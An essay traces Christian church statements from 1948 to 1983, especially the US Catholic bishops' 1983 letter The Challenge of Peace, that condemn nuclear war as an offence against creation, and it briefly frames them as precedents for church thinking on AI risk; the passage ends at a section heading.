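# Church statements on nuclear annihilation as an offense against creation, and their use as precedents for AI risk

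## Nuclear weapons and Christian teaching on creation before 1983

During the Cold War several churches taught that a nuclear war would wrong God as well as the people it killed, because it would ruin something God had made. The best-known versions of this teaching came from the Catholic bishops of the United States in 1983, the World Council of Churches between 1983 and 1990, and the United Methodist bishops in 1986. All of them draw on creation theology, the Christian teaching that God made, owns and values the world, and that humans therefore owe God something. Theologians call everything God made, living and non-living, the created order, and the phrase usually implies that God intended it to have a certain structure.

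These texts are relevant now because of AI risk, the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Churches have begun to make statements about AI, and nuclear weapons are the closest earlier case of an invention that they judged could end humanity.

### Deterrence and the just-war tests

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had built huge nuclear arsenals on this principle. In the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982), scientists from many countries counted some 50,000 nuclear weapons in the world, nearly all American or Soviet. They put the combined force at a million Hiroshima bombs. The Hiroshima bomb was equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT, so the total was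 roughly 15 billion tons, or about three tons for every person then alive.

The central committee of the World Council of Churches, looking back in 2014, described what a government takes on when it relies on such weapons. It must keep up a credible threat to use them. It must trust its enemies to manage their own risks well enough not to attack. And it must stand ready to throw away its own caution if they do attack. For Christian ethics the awkward part is the credible threat, since a government that means it has already formed the intention to do something that may be gravely wrong. (John Paul II nonetheless judged deterrence acceptable in June 1982, on conditions that the American bishops took up the next year.)

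Whether it would be gravely wrong is a question for the just-war tradition, a set of moral tests for when and how a state may fight a war. The two most relevant tests here are discrimination, which forbids any direct attack on non-combatants, and proportionality, which requires that the harm done not exceed the good the attacker can reasonably expect.

A bomb aimed at the people of a city fails the test of discrimination, however small it is. A strike on missile silos and air bases might pass that test but still fail proportionality. In October 1981 the Pontifical Academy, the Vatican's scientific body, brought together fourteen scientists who considered such a strike. John Paul II (1981) attached their study to his *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani*, then president of the UN General Assembly. They concluded that even an attack on military facilities alone would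 devastate the whole country, because bases are scattered, so many weapons would explode, and winds would carry the radiation to people far from any target.

Both tests concern what people do to other people. Damage to a forest or a species can count as one more harm in judging proportionality, but neither has immunity of its own.

### Dominion and stewardship

Biblical teaching on what humans owe the rest of creation comes mostly from the first two chapters of Genesis. In Genesis 1, God calls the seas, the plants and the animals good before making humans. God then makes humans in God's own image and tells them to fill the earth, subdue it and have dominion over fish, birds and every other living thing. In Genesis 2, God puts the first human in a garden "to till it and keep it". In the stewardship reading, dominion means caring for something that still belongs to God, and anyone who lays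 waste to the earth has broken the terms on which God handed it over.

Churches have differed in whether they emphasize dominion over creation or care for it. Section 34 of the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965, posted by the Vatican Observatory, 2017) teaches that humans received a mandate to subject the earth to themselves and to govern it "with justice and holiness". It concludes that centuries of human labour to improve the conditions of life accord with God's will. Dominion here is mainly permission for human work, subject to a moral condition. The World Council of Churches committee of 2014 emphasized care. Writing about nuclear power and nuclear weapons together, it cited the covenant that God makes in Genesis 9 with every living creature, and called it "a sinful misuse of God's creation" to use the atom's energy in ways that destroy life. Hardly anyone wrote about nuclear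 weapons in that way before 1983.

### Three charges against nuclear war

Church texts often conflate the charges that nuclear war kills the innocent, that it endangers humanity's future, and that it offends the Creator. Separating these charges helps because they need different evidence.

*The Challenge of Peace* (U.S. National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983) objects to the killing of innocent people and rules out any use of nuclear weapons to destroy population centres. This objection applies even to a single bomb on a single city. It also applied to the firebombing of cities with conventional bombs, and a person can accept it without any belief about God or the climate.

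The scientists' declaration of 1982 is a clear example of the charge about humanity's future. It held that the changed nature of war had put "generations yet unborn" in danger. Destroying one city would not end humanity's future, but using 50,000 warheads might, so the charge depends on the scientific evidence about the effects of a war on that scale.

The charge of offending the Creator is harder to define. The American bishops wrote in 1983 that theirs was the first generation since Genesis "with the power to threaten the created order". The World Council committee of 2014 wrote that to persist in the nuclear gamble "makes a mockery of our Creator". But Christians consider every grave wrong, including murder, a sin against God, so a church that calls nuclear war a sin against God may only be repeating, in religious language, that it kills the innocent. The charge is distinct when a church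 holds that the war would wrong God as the maker or owner of what it destroys. A rough test is whether the complaint would still stand if the war destroyed only fish and forests. Most of the statements from 1948 to 1982 fail this test.

### What authority the church bodies have

The bodies that made the statements of the 1980s differ a good deal in how far they can commit anyone.

The American Catholic statement was a pastoral letter, a public teaching document that bishops address to their church. Under the Code of Canon Law, as quoted in *Apostolos Suos* (John Paul II, 1998), bishops gathered in a national conference are authentic but not infallible teachers, and Catholics owe their teaching "religious respect". *Apostolos Suos* added that a conference's doctrinal declaration counts as authentic teaching if every bishop in it approves, or if two thirds approve and Rome gives its formal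 recognition. In 1983, before that procedure existed, the American bishops themselves distinguished how binding their statements were. They treated the immunity of non-combatants as a universally binding principle, but said that applications such as their judgment against the first use of nuclear weapons were "not binding in conscience", although Catholics should weigh them seriously.

The United Methodist Church's *Book of Discipline* allows only the General Conference, the church's legislative assembly, to speak officially for the church. The church expects the Council of Bishops, which consists of all active and retired bishops, to speak "to the Church and from the Church to the world" (*About the Council of Bishops*). A letter from the Council therefore carries the bishops' standing as leaders and teachers but is not the denomination's official position.

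The World Council of Churches is a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, and the Catholic Church is not a member. Its constitution and rules (World Council of Churches, 2023) bar it from legislating for its member churches. They also limit the authority of its public statements to the weight these carry "by their own truth and wisdom", so a member church can ignore any statement.

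### The World Council from Amsterdam to Evanston

The World Council held its First Assembly in Amsterdam in August 1948, three years after Hiroshima. The key text is the report of the assembly's fourth section, the World Council of Churches' *The Church and the International Disorder*. Under the heading "War is contrary to the will of God", the delegates declared that the part war plays in international life "is a sin against God and a degradation of man". Just before it stands a sentence calling war incompatible with the teaching and example of Jesus, and this closely follows a resolution that the world's Anglican bishops had passed in 1930, years before the atomic bomb. (The bishops quoted it again in 1968, in the Anglican Communion's *Resolution 8*, and this time added a condemnation of nuclear weapons.)

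The famous phrase of 1948 is about war in general. The delegates mentioned atomic weapons immediately afterwards, to explain why the problem had become more acute. Air forces and "atomic and other new weapons" had made indiscriminate destruction part of the whole conduct of modern war. In 2014, a World Council committee wrote that the First Assembly had declared war with atomic and other modern weapons to be the sin. That claim is narrower than the one the delegates made, and a more convenient precedent for a campaign against nuclear arms.

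The delegates did not agree on what followed. The just-war tradition, they wrote, "is now challenged", and they set out three positions that Christians among them held:

- Entering a war may sometimes be a duty, but modern war with its mass destruction can never be an act of justice.
- Without impartial institutions above the nations, military action is the last sanction of law, and citizens must defend the law by force if necessary.
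- Christians should refuse military service of every kind.

The report acknowledged a "deep sense of perplexity" and asked the churches to keep people of all three views in full fellowship. The assembly received it unanimously and commended it to the churches for study and action, but did not bind them to it. The assembly also adopted a constitution that prohibited legislating for member churches.

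The Amsterdam report touches on creation in two places. The delegates wrote that every person is created in God's image and must be free to answer God's call. They also wrote that the world is in God's hands, so God's purpose may be delayed but "cannot be finally frustrated". Theologians call this second idea providence, meaning that God continues to care for and govern the world. In 1948 it served as an argument against despair. Nobody in the section seems to have asked whether a war might destroy the world God was governing. Pikkarainen (2006), in *Voiko sota olla oikeutettu*, a Helsinki dissertation on the World Council's assemblies, sums up the early ones as holding that modern war was contrary to God's purposes and "the whole meaning of creation". Judging by this report, that summary is generous, because the delegates applied the word "created" only to human beings.

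The hydrogen bomb led church leaders to describe the nuclear danger as rebellion against the Creator. In February 1950, after President Truman decided to develop the weapon, the World Council's executive committee met in Geneva under the Bishop of Chichester and issued an appeal to governments. *Looking Back* (1950), in the Church of Scotland magazine Life and Work, gives the text. The committee called the bomb the latest step in a process that had turned war into "mass murder of human life". It said "Man's rebellion against his Creator" had gone so far that man would destroy himself unless something stopped it, and added, "All this is a perversion; it is a sin against God." It asked statesmen, scientists and ordinary citizens to consider how far their own conduct contributed to the danger of "world suicide", and urged governments to negotiate again. *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), published that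 March in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, carries much of the same text. It confirms the committee's role and the wording of the passages it prints, but does not include the sentences about rebellion and sin.

The appeal contains all three charges in a few lines. However, the offence against the Creator is human defiance, and the danger is to humankind. "World" in "world suicide" means the people in it. The committee did not mention animals, soil or sea. It again ended with providence, saying that the fate of mankind is in God's hands and that those who trust God need not fear.

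Other Christians judged the new weapon differently. According to Time magazine, the Vatican's newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, endorsed Truman's decision and indicated that no other course was practicable. The Federal Council of Churches, which brought together many American Protestant denominations, could not agree. Some members of its executive committee felt that the hydrogen bomb "does not present a new and different moral issue". That position is defensible for anyone who objects mainly to the killing of the innocent, because a larger bomb kills more of them but does not change the kind of wrong. Anyone who sees a new moral issue in the hydrogen bomb has to think that putting everyone at risk differs in kind from putting very many people at risk.

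Belief in creation could even make the danger look smaller, by giving Christians a reason for confidence. In a policy statement adopted in 1951, the National Council of Churches, the Federal Council's successor, found purpose and order in history "because the world is in the hands of God, who made it".

The World Council again addressed the scale of the nuclear threat at its Second Assembly, in Evanston, Illinois, in 1954. *Church Assembly Appeals For World Peace*, a newspaper report of the meeting, quotes the delegates as warning that "all mankind is vulnerable to a disaster from which there may be no escape". They also took no comfort in deterrence, because they thought fear could not reliably restrain a government tempted by the hope of total victory or desperate at the prospect of total defeat.

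### Vatican II and the destruction of cities

The Catholic Church issued its most authoritative judgment in December 1965, at the end of the Second Vatican Council. In section 80 of *Gaudium et Spes*, the bishops condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities or large areas with their people. They called it "a crime against God and man himself" that merits "unequivocal and unhesitating condemnation". The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* repeats this judgment almost word for word, and the American bishops cited it in 1983 as one of their fixed principles.

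The Second Vatican Council condemned indiscriminate attacks. The crime is defined by what the attacker aims at, so it covers indiscriminate attacks with conventional bombs but does not obviously cover a nuclear strike on a submarine at sea. The bishops also observed that if the great powers used their arsenals to the full, the two sides would slaughter each other almost completely, and the world would suffer widespread devastation and deadly after-effects. But they gave this as a reason to consider war "with an entirely new attitude", and the formal condemnation that follows is of attacks on cities and areas "along with their population".

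The bishops also did not explain why the crime is against God. The closest they come is in section 79, where they appeal to the permanent binding force of natural law, the moral law that Christians believe God has made known to every human conscience. The 1965 document contains all the materials for an argument from creation, but in sections 79 and 80 the bishops do not use the mandate over the earth that they set out some forty sections earlier, in section 34.

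Gaudium et Spes did not pass judgment on deterrence. It noted that many people regard deterrence as the most effective way to keep a peace of sorts, but said that, "Whatever be the facts about this method", the arms race was not a safe way to preserve peace. It also upheld governments' right to legitimate defence once they had exhausted every peaceful means.

### Hiroshima and the scientists

John Paul II, elected in 1978, often spoke about nuclear war and relied on scientists from early on. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 1980, he passed on a forecast of the effects of nuclear war that a group of scientists had given him. It listed immediate and delayed deaths, shrinking food supplies, dangerous genetic mutations and "alterations in the atmosphere".

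In *Address of His Holiness John Paul II to Scientists and Representatives*, delivered at Hiroshima on 25 February 1981, John Paul II (1981) gave the clearest statement that the nuclear threat extended beyond cities. He observed that in the past people could destroy a village, a town, a region, even a country. He then said, "Now, it is the whole planet that has come under threat." He drew the moral conclusion that humanity can survive from now on only "through a conscious choice and through a deliberate policy". On this view, people could no longer take survival for granted and had to keep choosing it.

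Church statements did not move steadily from the destruction of cities to the destruction of the planet. The World Council had spoken of world suicide in 1950, but the Catholic bishops returned to the destruction of cities in 1965, probably because a condemnation has to name an act that someone could order. When John Paul II spoke of the "planet" in 1981, he treated it chiefly as the place where humans live, although he did complain that irresponsible science does "grievous damage to the balance of nature". He appealed to the value of the human person, whom we must love for the person's own sake, and asked his audience to accept "the primacy of the person over things". He also set the bomb within a wider worry about technology, which people may pursue for its own sake, for profit or for power, "as if one should always do what is technically possible".

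John Paul II delivered his *Appeal for Peace at Hiroshima* to a general audience at the Peace Memorial the same day. The Creator appears at the end, in a prayer addressed "to the Creator of nature and man". The pope asks for wisdom, strength and peace on behalf of the victims of war, but does not present God as an injured party.

The Academy's study followed eight months later, in October 1981, and its argument was medical. Its fourteen scientists cited an official estimate that a one-megaton bomb exploding over the centre of a city of about two million people would kill 250,000, severely injure 500,000 and destroy 180 square kilometres of property. About 5,000 of the 18,000 hospital beds in and around such a city would remain relatively undamaged, enough for one injured person in a hundred. To show how much care one patient can need, they described a twenty-year-old severely burned in a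 car accident in Boston, who received 140 litres of plasma, had six operations and died on the thirty-third day. They argued that because doctors could not treat the casualties of a nuclear war, the only remedy was prevention, as with an incurable disease. The group was cautious about everything outside medicine. They wrote that radiation would contaminate soil, forests and livestock, and that other biological and "even geophysical effects" were likely, but that they did not know enough to predict them.

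John Paul II sent delegations from the Academy to present these findings to the leaders of nuclear powers. Physics Today published an account from the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who was on the Washington visit. President Reagan gave the delegates about fifteen minutes and did not ask them to sit down. He agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important but held that the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength, which he thought it lacked. Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and Leonid Brezhnev gave their visitors more time, and Brezhnev offered to work further with the Vatican on the issue.

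In August 1982 John Paul II still described the stakes in human terms. He told scientists meeting at Erice in Sicily that nuclear war puts in question "the very survival of mankind" and the heritage of human civilization (Holy See, 1982).

On 24 September 1982 presidents of scientific academies and other scientists, whom the Pontifical Academy had convened in Rome, presented the pope with a declaration that went further. It warned that large-scale use of nuclear weapons could set off "major and irreversible ecological and genetic changes, whose limits cannot be predicted". The declaration treated the living world as at risk along with humanity, but it was a scientific statement and used no doctrine of creation. Its warning was also a guess about an open question. Research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, reached the public only in late 1983. Jonathan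 Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* had brought human extinction into public argument earlier in 1982.

The scientists invited by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences called on all nations never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and appealed to religious leaders to proclaim "the grave human issues at stake". Cardinal Franz König of Vienna and Theodore Hesburgh, the president of the University of Notre Dame, then invited eleven religious leaders, including Muslims, to spend two days with six of the scientists. The resulting statement, reprinted in Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders* (1983), was dated 15 January 1983, less than four months after the appeal. The signers wrote that humanity for the first time had the power to destroy itself, that no cause could justify the death and destruction of a nuclear war, and that believers have a first duty to "praise our Creator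 and revere the life given us". The last clause makes creation a reason for opposing nuclear war, but the signers mentioned only human life and left out the scientists' warning about irreversible ecological change. One signer, Archbishop John Roach, was president of the American Catholic bishops' conference, which was then working on its own letter.

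## The Challenge of Peace: the US Catholic bishops' letter of 1983

Archbishop Roach's conference took two and a half years to write the letter. After their general meeting of November 1980, the American bishops appointed a five-member drafting committee chaired by Joseph Bernardin, who became archbishop of Chicago and a cardinal during the work. According to a note in the printed edition, published by the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in July 1983, the first draft dates from June 1982 and the second from November 1982. A third went to the bishops in April 1983, and they adopted the final text in Chicago on 3 May.

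### Drafts and votes

American bishops had rarely opposed their government's weapons. *Bishops and the Bomb*, Time's article on their November 1982 meeting, said that as a group they had been "almost jingoist" and that Protestants had led the American moral debate about the bomb since 1945.

Bernardin's committee consulted current and former officials, military experts, moral theologians, biblical scholars and many peace organizations, according to *Indiana bishops endorse enthusiastic response to war and peace letter* (Wadelton, 1983). The bishops wrote that they had heard from people who spent their lives protesting against American nuclear strategy and from people responsible for it, and they called the experience "sobering and perplexing".

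The bishops debated the second draft in November 1982. According to Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb*, they overwhelmingly supported its general thrust, and some thought the church had at last shed an "immigrant mentality" that had kept it out of public controversy. Time reported that they also wanted a stronger biblical and theological rationale, and that only four voted against holding a special meeting the following May to finish the letter.

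On 18 and 19 January 1983 the Americans met representatives of European bishops' conferences at the Vatican. Several of the Europeans came from countries that relied on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and their views of the draft differed. The English and Scottish bishops' views were closer to the Americans', according to *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983), in The Press. The Italians had made only one main statement on nuclear arms, about American missiles planned for Sicily. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter*, Bernardin said that everyone agreed on the church's principles and that any differences came from applying them to "concrete reality".

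The third draft addressed some of the critics' objections. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US welcomes a change in bishops' A-arms letter* (1983), the State Department welcomed the draft because it distinguished more clearly between binding principles and their practical application and noted the Soviet Union's ambitions and human rights record. The committee had also replaced a call to "halt" new nuclear weapons systems with a call to "curb" them, partly to distance the letter from the political campaign for a nuclear freeze.

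In Chicago the bishops reversed that change almost at once. Lackey (1983), in *Bishops approve pastoral on war and peace by overwhelming margin*, reported that only about 25 of the roughly 275 bishops present stood up to oppose restoring "halt". As a concession they added a footnote dissociating themselves from any one political initiative. They then passed a series of amendments from Archbishop John Quinn of San Francisco. The third draft had called starting a nuclear war "an unjustifiable moral risk", and Quinn's wording made it "morally unjustifiable". Quinn thought this vote was the real turning point of the meeting. (The older phrase survives in paragraph 194 of the final letter, where the bishops apply it to the indirect effects of starting such a war.)

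The bishops worked through more than 500 proposed amendments in two days and accepted nearly 175, most of them uncontroversial. Wadelton, reporting the reaction of Bishop George Fulcher, one of the drafters, wrote that the accepted amendments consistently made the rejection of nuclear arms more explicit. That is true of the best-known ones, but the bishops also deleted a statement that the church had endorsed conscientious objection itself, and they added passages on devotion to Mary and on eating less on Fridays as a penance. The final vote was 238 to 9.

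### How the bishops use creation

Only a few of the letter's 339 numbered paragraphs are about creation. Together they form an argument that begins with human beings and extends to everything else God made.

In paragraph 15 the bishops place the transcendence of God and the dignity of the human person at the centre of Catholic social teaching. They call the person "the clearest reflection of God's presence in the world" and an expression of God's creative work. Because God is the Lord of life, each human life is sacred, and people who think about a war that might obliterate life on a huge scale should do so with "fear of the Lord". So far this is the familiar charge that nuclear war kills the innocent, with an explanation of why that offends God.

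In its survey of the Old Testament, *The Challenge of Peace* describes peace as a gift from God that belongs to the community more than to the individual and extends to the rest of the world. True peace, the bishops write in paragraph 32, meant restoring right order "not just among peoples, but within all of creation". The people of Israel lived with war and injustice instead, so they came to hope for a final age in which God would save all peoples and all creation (paragraphs 36 and 37). The bishops quote Isaiah's picture of that age, when justice will dwell in the wilderness and people will live in "quiet resting places". Teaching about the final destiny of humanity and the world is called eschatology.

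In their survey of the Bible, the bishops present the healing of creation as something God has promised, and they derive no duty toward forests or seas from it. They also don't conclude there that a war that wrecks the living world is about as far from peace as possible, although this follows if peace means creation in its right order.

Nuclear weapons and creation meet in paragraphs 122 to 124. The bishops quote John Paul II's remark at Hiroshima that the whole planet is now under threat, and say that it shows why the moral problem is also a religious one. The argument then runs as follows:

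1. The arsenal of either superpower gives people the capacity to threaten the entire planet, which no earlier age could imagine.
2. Believers therefore read the Book of Genesis "with a new awareness", since it tells how God made what people can now threaten.
3. "Every sinful act is a confrontation of the creature and the creator."
4. The weapons now endanger the human person, civilization "and even the created order itself", so nuclear war shows the meaning of sin "in its most graphic dimensions".

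The third step applies to every sin, but the fourth sets nuclear war apart because there the creature confronts the Creator by attacking the Creator's work as a whole. Even there, the bishops write of sin becoming more "graphic" without saying whether they mean that nuclear war is a different kind of wrong or only that it makes an old kind of wrong easier to see.

Still, the bishops list the created order separately from persons and civilization, so part of their objection would apply even to a war that destroyed only fish and forests. The same is true of hardly any earlier church statement.

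The letter's factual premise is weaker than its theology. In paragraph 3 the bishops write that nuclear war threatens "the existence of our planet". In a footnote, they cite the scientists' declaration of September 1982 for the claim that a superpower can threaten the entire planet. Those scientists feared terrible damage to civilization and the living world, but such damage falls well short of the end of the planet.

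Elsewhere in the letter, the bishops mostly describe creation as a gift to human beings. In paragraph 202 they write that the Creator has provided the world and its resources for the benefit of the whole human family, and they use this as a reason for a foreign policy that respects the citizens of every nation. They come closest to stewardship near the end, where they write that the risen Christ does not solve people's problems for them but sustains them "as we take responsibility for his work of creation". They then close with God's promise of a new heaven and a new earth, from the Book of Revelation.

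Crisis Magazine's *the bishops pastoral beginning not end*, a sympathetic commentary on the third draft, made more of stewardship than the bishops did. It credited them with taking seriously the command in Genesis to be stewards of creation. It then argued politically that good stewards look for workable policies in a world where most people are not pacifists, rather than disarming and trusting that "God will provide". Stewardship here becomes an argument for managing the nuclear danger carefully, which could be used to defend deterrence as easily as to attack it.

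### Two versions of one sentence

The letter's best-known sentence about creation has two versions. In paragraph 331, the bishops write that theirs is the first generation since Genesis with "the power to virtually destroy God's creation". In the official summary, the sentence ends "with the power to threaten the created order". The sentences on either side are the same in both texts.

The bishops gave no reason for the difference in either place, but part of the history is clear. A summary had accompanied the third draft. In Chicago the bishops decided to withhold it until Bernardin's committee wrote a new version reflecting their amendments, and to vote on the new version by mail. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Summary The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pamphlet edition from that October, confirms that the bishops approved the summary separately. Its introduction states that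 the summary is "not part of the text of the pastoral" and that anyone who uses it should make this clear.

The milder wording may echo paragraph 123, where the bishops had already written that the weapons threaten the created order. Or the committee may have wanted something easier to defend, since critics could object that no creature has the power to destroy what God made. The word "virtually" is already a hedge against that objection. Both explanations are guesses. The phrase "virtually destroy God's creation" has the better claim to be the bishops' own statement because it is in the text they adopted in Chicago.

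The milder version is also more careful, because threatening something only means putting it at risk, and the scientists' declaration supports that much.

### Cities, first use and limited war

The first judgment in *The Challenge of Peace* on what governments may do is that nobody may use nuclear weapons, or any other instrument of mass slaughter, to destroy population centres (paragraphs 147 to 149). The ban applies even in retaliation for a strike on American cities, because the people who would die are not responsible for what their government did. The letter also says that no Christian may carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants. The bishops say they put this judgment first because the immunity of non-combatants matters so much to the ethics of war and nuclear weapons put it under such strain.

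More controversially, the bishops could not see any situation in which starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale", would be justified (paragraph 150). This conflicted with NATO's plan to use nuclear weapons, probably small ones at first, if it was losing a conventional war in Europe.

This argument rests on the probability of escalation, not on a claim that one small warhead fired at a column of tanks would itself kill too many civilians. The bishops say that nobody could count on the war stopping there. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle would probably lose control, use more weapons and widen their targets. Their notes quote four former officials, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, who wrote that no one had given a persuasive reason to believe that any use of nuclear weapons could reliably stay limited. The notes also quote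 a former deputy commander of the US Army in Europe, who saw no way to control escalation given the lack of information and the pressure of time.

The bishops concluded that a nuclear war had only a remote chance of staying limited and that escalation would be appalling, so no rational political objective could justify the risk. They added that nobody had used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and that whoever did so would break a barrier that protected everyone.

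NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons helped to deter a conventional attack, so the bishops did not ask NATO to drop it immediately. They urged it to move rapidly toward a policy of no first use while it built up an adequate non-nuclear defence, and admitted that this would take time. They reluctantly accepted that strengthening conventional forces might be justified, although they did not want to make the world "safe for conventional war".

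The bishops did not ban a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack, but they asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether they could make precise decisions under such stress, whether commanders could keep to selected targets, and whether anyone could rule out computer errors. They also asked whether even a "limited" war would kill millions of people, and what radiation, famine and economic collapse would do afterwards. Under the just-war tradition, a war must offer a reasonable hope of bringing about justice and peace, and the bishops placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought a nuclear exchange could do so (paragraphs 157 to 161). Later in the letter, they expressed "profound skepticism" about the morality of any use of nuclear weapons.

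The bishops were sceptical that any use of nuclear weapons could be justified, but they did not prohibit every use. This mattered for deterrence because they also taught that nobody may intend to do what is wrong. If every use of nuclear weapons were wrong, a government could not rightly intend to retaliate, and its deterrent would have to be a bluff. The bishops avoided this conclusion by leaving open a small possibility of justified retaliation.

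### The conditional acceptance of deterrence

The Second Vatican Council had declined to judge deterrence, but John Paul II did so in a June 1982 message to the United Nations General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. The bishops quote his message at length.

Pope John Paul II began by describing how the arms race sustains itself. No power admits to wanting war, yet each distrusts the others and arms against them. He noted that many people believe this is the only way to keep the peace, and he traced the idea to the Roman maxim that anyone who wants peace should prepare for war. He then said that in current conditions, deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided that it is a step toward progressive disarmament and not an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, since it always carries a real danger of explosion.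 Two months later, he wrote to scientists at an international seminar that deterrence could not be a final goal or a secure way of protecting peace.

The pope's permission for deterrence therefore depended on conditions at the time, a balance of forces and movement toward disarmament. He did not say how to tell whether a particular government met these requirements.

The American bishops tried to do that for the United States. They understood the pope to be weighing two dangers. One was nuclear war. The other was that nations without protection would lose their independence and freedom. They arrived at "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" of deterrence, usually called conditional acceptance, and said that they could not consider it adequate as a long-term basis for peace (paragraph 186). In paragraph 188 they set out three criteria:

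- Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Planning for long series of nuclear strikes, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war, is unacceptable.
- An arsenal sufficient to deter is enough, and the search for nuclear superiority is wrong.
- Deterrence must be a step toward disarmament, so people should judge every new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

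The criterion of sufficiency corresponds to the pope's words about balance, and the criterion of disarmament to his phrase "a step on the way." The rule against planning to fight and win a nuclear war goes beyond the passages the bishops quote. They derived it from their own account of the purpose of deterrence, and it applied directly to American policy at the time.

The bishops opposed weapons that were both vulnerable to attack and able to destroy the other side's missiles quickly, because such weapons seemed useful mainly for striking first. In a note, they added that several experts would put the MX and Pershing II missiles in this category. They called for immediate, verifiable agreements between the superpowers to halt new nuclear weapons, deep cuts in existing arsenals, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They also wanted short-range weapons removed from places where an advancing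 army might overrun them, since commanders there would have to use them quickly or lose them.

The bishops' long-term goal went beyond arms control. Near the end of the letter, they asked the US government to propose that the United Nations start work on a global authority with the equipment to watch the whole earth for preparations for war and the power to enforce its decisions on every nation. They thought it might take decades to build.

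### Sixty targets in Moscow

The letter applies the two main just-war tests to a real plan. The bishops had asked the Reagan administration whether the United States aimed its weapons at civilians. William Clark, the national security adviser, replied in January 1983 that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such". He said the targets were the Soviet armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war. The government would not promise to spare cities altogether, he explained, because the Soviet Union might then move its war-fighting capability into them.

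The bishops had also learned from published studies that the American war plan identified 60 "military" targets inside Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole.

The principle of discrimination concerns what the attacker intends. A planner who targets a command post or an arms factory in Moscow can foresee that people in the surrounding streets will die, but does not intend their deaths. The attack would succeed just as well if they had all left the day before. If Clark's assurance was honest, the plan passes this test. The bishops accepted that it did, "in principle at least".

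A judgment of proportionality must also include unintended harm. Moscow had about eight million people. Administration officials agreed with the bishops that civilian deaths would quickly become catastrophic once either side had used a substantial number of weapons, and that a large exchange confined to military targets might kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. The benefit to be weighed against these deaths would be the destruction of some command posts and factories in a war that had already gone nuclear. The bishops judged that a strike on such targets in populated areas could be disproportionate "even though not intentionally indiscriminate" (paragraph 182).

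More accurate weapons would not necessarily help. Each explosion would kill fewer people, but leaders might be more willing to start a nuclear war, and many accurate weapons together would still kill a very large number of people. The bishops were unusually sharp with anyone who relied on intention alone, writing that it would be "moral casuistry" to defend a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people because they lived near a military target.

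According to the bishops' own summary, a strategy of deterrence may not include the intention to use nuclear weapons in a way that violates the principle of discrimination or proportionality. If strikes on Moscow would be disproportionate, then the United States may not intend them, and a large part of the actual American deterrent fails the bishops' conditions. The bishops did not draw this conclusion about the American plan as a whole. They said only that any government's claim to have a morally acceptable deterrent needed the closest scrutiny.

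### Whether any ruling depends on creation

The bishops do not mention creation or the Creator between paragraphs 142 and 199, where all of these rulings appear. They ban attacks on cities because non-combatants are immune from attack, rule against first use because it risks escalation, and question limited war because it offers no reasonable hope of success. They base their position on deterrence on John Paul II's judgment and their own assessment of American policy. None of the rulings depends on the letter's passages on Genesis and the created order.

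The letter comes closest to a link earlier, in paragraph 103, where the bishops quote the scientists' warning about irreversible ecological changes while explaining proportionality and discrimination. But they don't weigh damage to the living world there as a harm in its own right. The disproportionate harm they name is the destruction of "civilization as we know it".

The rulings depend on a doctrine of creation in a looser sense, though it concerns only human beings. Non-combatants have immunity because human life is sacred, and the bishops believe it is sacred because God made it. The bishops held that people without their faith could reach the same moral norms through reason and conscience, so they wrote for two audiences (paragraphs 16 and 17). The passage on Genesis addresses "people of faith". The rulings also had to persuade senators and generals, so it made sense to base them on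 arguments that did not require belief in a Creator.

The bishops therefore use the creation passages to show what is at stake and the just-war tests to judge particular cases. The two do not fit together perfectly. In paragraph 124, straight after the passage on Genesis, the bishops call nuclear weapons "a power which should never be used" and say that people "cannot afford to make one serious mistake". Taken literally, the first statement rules out even the limited retaliation that they later leave open. The second is a strong argument against deterrence of any kind, because two governments that keep thousands of weapons ready to fire risk a serious mistake every day. If the bishops had based their policy conclusions on the creation passages, those conclusions might well have been stricter.

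A later Commonweal piece praised the care with which the bishops had handled their authority. It quoted the "since Genesis" passage and found the words just as applicable to the planetary environmental crisis. They are, because the letter's creation language is only loosely connected to its rulings. A passage general enough to fit both threats cannot settle whether to deploy the MX missile.

### Grades of authority

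The bishops distinguish binding principles from applications, which Catholics may in the end reject because the applications depend on facts that may change and that people of good will may interpret differently. In paragraph 9, the bishops also list statements by recent popes and Vatican II that they reaffirm.

In the Moscow example, the principle of proportionality binds everyone, while the judgment that a given strike would be disproportionate is an application of that principle. In a note to their ruling on first use, the bishops repeat that the ruling lacks the force of the principles behind it. Time's *The Bishops Stand Firm* described the third draft in the same way, with only the universal principles of justice and the need to strive for peace as binding.

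The bishops showed the same restraint toward people whose work involved the weapons. They asked military commanders to plan for as little death and destruction as possible, and said that an officer who refused an order to harm innocent civilians would show courage. They did not tell workers in the arms industry to resign, but said the Catholic community should support those who left for reasons of conscience and offer guidance to those who stayed.

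The creation passages do not fit neatly into any of these grades. Catholics are bound to believe that God made the world, but bishops have no special authority on the factual question of whether the superpowers could destroy it, or even seriously threaten it. The letter's most famous sentence combines the doctrine with the factual claim.

### Objections from the right

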